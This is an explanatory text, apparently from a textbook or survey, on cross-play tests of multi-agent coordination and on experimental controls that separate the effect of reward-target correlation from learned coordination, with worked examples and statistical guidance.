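The average is 10 in self-play (the diagonal) but only 20/6, or about 3.3, in cross-play. If half the runs settled on each action, the cross-play average over many runs would approach 5, the same as choosing actions at random. The diagonal helps to explain a low cross-play score. An agent that also does badly with its own partner may simply be weak, but these agents do well with their own partners and fail in cross-play because they follow different conventions.

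Agents can earn the same score in self-play and cross-play without having found the best outcome. If relative overgeneralization leads every training run in the climbing game to the outcome worth 7, agents from different runs will also earn 7 when paired, although 11 was possible.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) made cross-play a prominent test with *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few hints. Agents trained with an existing method averaged about 24 out of 25 points in self-play but less than 3 in cross-play. Agents in such a game can develop private codes, such as using a hint about one colour to tell a partner which card to play.

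Other-Play prevents agents from developing codes that depend on arbitrary labels. During training, it randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game, such as the colours in Hanabi, for one of the players. A code tied to a particular colour then stops working, so agents have to find strategies that work despite the relabelling. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of the same method to about 15.

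In a simpler game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers earns 1, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. Ordinary training settles on one of the nine, so agents from two separate runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Other-Play treats the nine levers as interchangeable, so its agents choose the tenth and reliably earn 0.9. The method requires knowing which parts of a game are interchangeable, and it can't help in the pure coordination game, where neither action stands out.

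Cross-play between runs of one algorithm may also be too easy a test, because the resulting agents can share habits that come from the algorithm. Melting Pot tests agents with partners that its designers trained in advance. Developers can train their agents in the same environment, but not with these partners. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios, where they have to cope with a few newcomers, and the minority in others, where they have to fit in with an established group. The score is the average reward of the tested agents only.

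Melting Pot also includes mixed-motive games, so partners may be exploitative as well as unfamiliar. For example, Duque and colleagues tested agents in Commons Harvest with partners that overharvested. A low score there could mean that the tested agents failed to coordinate or that their partners exploited them. Records of who harvested what, and when, would help distinguish the two.

Newer tests measure how well agents coordinate with people. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues trained stand-ins for human Hanabi players on records of human games. Researchers can test their agents with these stand-ins through a controlled system but can't download them for training. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single partner across a huge number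 of generated environments. These agents then worked better with real people than agents trained with competing methods did. Varying the environment may stop agents from relying on habits that work in only one setting.

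## Testing whether goal alignment caused a change in performance

A group of agents often gets more reward after a designer aligns their goals, but this doesn't prove that the agents learned to work together better, because the task may have become easier. Even a perfect controller can satisfy the agents' goals more fully when their goals are similar, so an experiment has to separate that gain from any improvement in the agents' behaviour.

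Farzulla describes how testing the effect of goal alignment went wrong in one series of experiments, and how a later control study, *Four Ways to Manufacture a Coordination Finding* (2026), addressed the problem. The original experiment combined five levels each of goal similarity, reward size and observation noise. Several of its main results came from the experiment's design.

### A benefit without any learning

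Suppose two agents control one shared variable x, such as the temperature of a room. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between x and its own target. If the targets are 2 and 8, the best compromise is x = 5, which gives each agent a loss of 9. If the targets are 4 and 6, the best compromise is still 5, but each agent's loss is 1. Each agent's loss has fallen by 8, although the agents do the same thing. If each agent has its own room, both can reach their targets, and the loss is 0 for either pair of targets.

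Reward correlation changes along with the loss. If x is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, the correlation is −0.64 for targets of 2 and 8 and +0.32 for targets of 4 and 6. An experimenter could therefore find a strong link between reward correlation and performance even if every agent always acted perfectly.

With n agents and equal weights, the average loss is

(x − τ̄)² + V,

where τ̄ is the average target and V is the variance of the targets around it. The agents can remove the first term by choosing x = τ̄, but no behaviour can remove V. If the targets come from distributions with the same mean and variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, then V averages v(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n. For four agents this is 0 when the targets always coincide, 0.75v when they are unrelated, and v at ρ = −1/3, the lowest correlation that four agents can have. Moving from unrelated to identical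 targets therefore changes the unavoidable loss three times as much as moving from unrelated to fully opposed ones. Harm from opposition will be harder to detect in such an experiment than a benefit from alignment.

This problem arises when an experimenter changes the agents' goals and then scores them on how well they achieve the new goals. Reward exchange avoids it if the score is the total reward before sharing, because the highest possible total is then the same at every level of sharing. Nisioti and colleagues avoided it by varying alignment during training and giving all agents matching goals in the tests.

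### Where the original results came from

Farzulla's agents could raise or lower a variable by 1, within a fixed range, or leave it unchanged. They learned by independent Q-learning or by VDN, which adds the agents' values to get a team value.

When Farzulla generated the agents' targets with a program that could produce negative correlations, opposed agents showed no advantage in coordination over agents with unrelated goals. In the original results, opposed agents had seemed to coordinate better, but their targets came from the program mentioned earlier, which could not produce negative correlations, so the agents in the supposedly opposed groups had similar goals.

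A setting called "stakes", which seemed to matter most, multiplied every reward by the same number. At a setting of 5, the loss of 9 in the example becomes 45 without any change in behaviour. Dividing the score by the multiplier removes this effect, but any remaining difference may still reflect the learning algorithm, because larger rewards produce larger updates to the agents' networks. Farzulla therefore doesn't treat even the corrected scores as evidence of which setting matters most. Observation noise explained only about 0.8% of the variation in the original experiment.

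Clipping targets at the edge of the permitted range weakened opposition more than alignment. The variable could not fall below 0. If targets are normally distributed around 0, this limit shrinks a correlation of −0.33 between targets to −0.22 between the best values the agents can reach, while a correlation of 0.8 falls only to 0.75. An experiment with such targets therefore compares strong alignment with weakened opposition. Later runs placed the targets around the middle of the range.

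Finally, the scores came from the last part of training, when the agents were still updating their policies and choosing 1% of their actions at random. Random actions can distort comparisons between shared and private variables. With four agents, at least one acts at random in about 4% of steps, and when the variable is shared, that action affects all four.

### The controls

The quickest control is to check the correlation before training starts. An experimenter can generate thousands of sets of targets in seconds and compare the requested correlation with the actual one. Farzulla recommends stopping the experiment if the difference exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. The check should cover both the targets and the best values that agents can reach. After training, it should also cover the states that the agents visit, because opposition can disappear at any of these points.

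Another control gives each agent its own variable. An independent Q-learner then faces the same task regardless of the other agents' goals, so alignment should have no effect on average. If an effect appears, something else must have changed with the correlation, such as how far the targets lie from the starting point. This is less certain for VDN because its agents learn from the team's reward, so the other agents' losses can still disturb their training. Farzulla found no effect of alignment for VDN agents with private variables, but did not test whether any effect was small enough to ignore.

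The experimenter can also share some variables and keep others private. Farzulla compared four levels of sharing and kept the agents' targets, starting networks and test conditions the same across all four. The estimated benefit of alignment rose with every increase in the fraction of variables shared.

One would expect this even without learning. Suppose a task has four variables, and two agents' targets for each variable are either 2 and 8 or 4 and 6. Each shared variable then adds 8 to the benefit of having the closer targets.

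| Shared variables | Loss per agent, targets 2 and 8 | Loss per agent, targets 4 and 6 | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 36 | 4 | 32 |

A rising benefit therefore confirms that sharing matters, but doesn't show that aligned agents behave better. A clear departure from a straight line would be more informative, but Farzulla's estimates were too imprecise to establish the curve's shape. Sharing a variable also makes credit assignment harder. To separate this effect from the effect of conflict over the variable, Farzulla suggests varying the difficulty of credit assignment while leaving the rules for moving the variable unchanged.

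To measure what agents have learned, researchers can freeze the agents' policies, switch off random actions and test the agents from new starting points. They can then restore individual sources of error to see how much each one lowers performance. The control study distinguishes four such scores.

| Score | Agents still learning | Observation noise | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late training | Yes | As in training | 1% |
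| Frozen, clean | No | None | None |
| Frozen, with noise | No | As in training | None |
| Frozen, with noise and exploration | No | As in training | 1% |

Which score to use depends on the purpose. The clean score is best for judging the learned policies, while the score with noise is more relevant to robots whose sensors will be just as noisy in use.

### Splitting the performance gap into four parts

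Even a frozen policy can score poorly for reasons unrelated to the policy. The control study therefore compares the agents with the best attainable joint controller, a program that chooses all the agents' moves together. The controller has the same starting points, permitted moves and amount of time as the agents.

The total gap is the difference between the agents' average reward R^π and the ideal reward R*, which every agent would get if it were always exactly at its target. It splits into four parts:

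R* − R^π = (R* − R_cont) + (R_cont − R_lat) + (R_lat − R_dyn) + (R_dyn − R^π).

1. Feasibility, R* − R_cont, is the loss at the best single compromise, the value V in the earlier formula if the compromise lies within the permitted range.
2. Reachable states, R_cont − R_lat, is the extra loss if the agents can't land exactly on that compromise because they move in fixed steps.
3. Travel time, R_lat − R_dyn, is the extra loss while even the best controller is still on its way from the start.
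4. Remaining policy error, R_dyn − R^π, is what the learned policies lose compared with the best controller.

For example, suppose two agents share a variable that starts at 0. Their moves add up, so together they can change it by up to 2 per step. Their score is the average loss over the five positions they reach in five steps. Each agent pushes the variable towards its own target. The table compares targets of 2 and 7 with targets of 4 and 5. Both pairs average 4.5.

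| Part of the gap | Targets 2 and 7 | Targets 4 and 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6.00 |
| Reachable states | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Travel time | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Remaining policy error | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Total | 9.30 | 1.70 | 7.60 |

The best controller moves the variable to 2, then to 4, and stays there. With targets of 2 and 7, the two agents instead get stuck at 3, where one pushes down and the other up. Aligning the targets reduces the gap by 7.6, but 6.0 of this (79%) would occur with any controller.

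In this example, all of the remaining policy error comes from conflict between the agents, each of which pursues its own goal, so this error is not purely a failure to learn. Farzulla notes that it can also include losses from limited information, since the joint controller acts for all the agents at once while each agent decides alone. A comparison group trained on the sum of both rewards could help show how much of the error comes from conflicting goals.

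The parts can also move in opposite directions. Alignment might reduce the feasibility loss by 10 and increase the policy error by 2, for a total improvement of 8. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the agents coordinated better, even though their policies fell further short of what was possible.

An earlier, longer edition of the paper attributed the whole benefit of alignment to feasibility. A comparison with the exact joint controller, made after the targets were centred in the permitted range, showed that policy error also contributed. The contribution of each depended on where the targets lay.

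### What survived the controls

Agents that shared variables still did better when their goals were aligned. A rerun scored the same agents late in training and again after they were frozen, and the benefit appeared in both scores. This supports the fairly narrow conclusion that agents competing to set the same variable do better when their targets are similar. Part of the benefit arises because similar targets are easier to compromise between.

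The measured effect of opposed goals varied with the experimental design. In the original setup with a corrected sampler, opposed agents did better than agents with unrelated goals at some reward scales and worse at others. No comparison remained significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when researchers run several tests. In the frozen rerun, opposed agents did worse in all four combinations of reward scale and learning method, but only one difference remained significant. Once the targets were centred, opposed agents did worse at both reward scales and with both learning methods.

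Farzulla's proposed formula for friction, a single score meant to predict how badly a group would coordinate, did not survive. It was

F = σ(1 + ε)/(1 + α),

where α is alignment, σ is the size of the stakes and ε is the share of relevant information that is missing. A model with a separate term for each factor predicted the results better.

The formula also got the relationship between alignment and information wrong. With σ = 1, a complete loss of information adds 1/(1 + α) to F. This is 1.5 for four fully opposed agents, 1 for agents with unrelated goals and 0.5 for perfectly aligned ones, so the formula predicts that noise does less harm as alignment rises. In the experiment, noise did more harm as alignment rose. Farzulla had verified the formula's algebra with the proof assistant Lean, but that doesn't show that the formula describes how agents behave.

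These controls were exploratory, and Farzulla designed most of them after finding the errors, so they need an independent replication with the analysis fixed in advance. They also used one family of environments, with squared losses, small moves and only two learning methods. The experiments varied the correlation between targets, which is narrower than goal alignment in general. In games such as Clean Up, where agents have to discover long sequences of useful actions, learning may account for much more of the benefit.

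### A protocol for new experiments

The errors and controls suggest the following order of work.

1. **Choose the measure.** State what alignment means in the experiment, for example reward correlation over a fixed set of states or the share of episodes with a common goal. Decide which size of effect would matter in practice.
2. **Manipulate it.** Change the agents' goals or reward weights and keep everything else the same, including the range of each agent's targets, the size of the rewards and the amount of training. If the method shares rewards, record them both before and after sharing.
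3. **Verify it.** Measure the alignment that the agents actually received, before training and again in the states they visit. Discard a setting labelled "opposed" if the correlation isn't negative.
4. **Fix the outcome.** Before seeing any results, choose one main score, such as the reward of frozen policies from a fixed set of new starting points. Report scores from late training separately, and measure coordination directly as well.
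5. **Add controls.** Include a version in which alignment cannot matter, a version with partial sharing, and agents that act at random. Calculate the best attainable joint result if the task is small enough. In a large task, the best result from any known method is a usable substitute, but it may understate how much the agents could improve.
6. **Run enough seeds.** A seed sets the random numbers used in a training run. Repeat the whole of training with new seeds, because further test episodes with the same agents can't replace further training runs.

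*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) illustrates why the last step matters. The researchers trained several teams with each of five common algorithms, changing only the seed. Agents generally received more reward with the partners they had trained with than with agents from another run of the same algorithm, which suggests the runs produced different conventions. The researchers chose tasks where this effect was large, so it may be weaker elsewhere. Where it occurs, testing a single run, even for a million episodes, covers only one of the conventions the method can produce.

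The arithmetic favours more runs too. With n training runs and m test episodes per run, the standard error of the average score is

√(s_run²/n + s_ep²/(nm)),

where s_run is the standard deviation between runs and s_ep the standard deviation between episodes within a run. Suppose these are 10 and 30. Five runs with 1,000 test episodes each give a standard error of 4.5. Twenty runs with only 50 episodes each give 2.4, with a fifth as many test episodes in total.

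The number of runs needed depends on the difference the experimenter wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

7.84(s₁² + s₂²)/d²

runs, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs in the two groups. In the three-agent task used to test ELIGN, the best baseline scored 139 and the best variant 156, with standard errors of 14 and 5 over five runs. These correspond to standard deviations of about 31 and 11, so confirming a difference of 17 would take about 30 runs per group. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviations, so 30 is a rough figure as well.

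Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The experimenter gives both groups the same targets and starting points, then analyzes the difference within each pair of matching runs, which cancels out some of the variation between runs. If the two groups have equal standard deviations and the correlation between matching runs is 0.5, half as many runs are enough.

Every extra comparison raises the risk of a false positive. With four independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 19%. Under the Holm correction, the smallest of the four p-values has to be below 0.0125, the next below 0.0167, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Farzulla recommends deciding before the experiment which comparisons belong to the same set, and labelling any analysis added later as exploratory.

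A non-significant result is not enough to show that alignment makes no difference, because the confidence interval may still include differences large enough to matter. Suppose a difference of 5 points would matter, and the estimated difference is 2 with a standard error of 3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 8, which includes both zero and 5. With a standard error of 1, the interval would run from about 0 to 4, and an experimenter could rule out a difference of 5.
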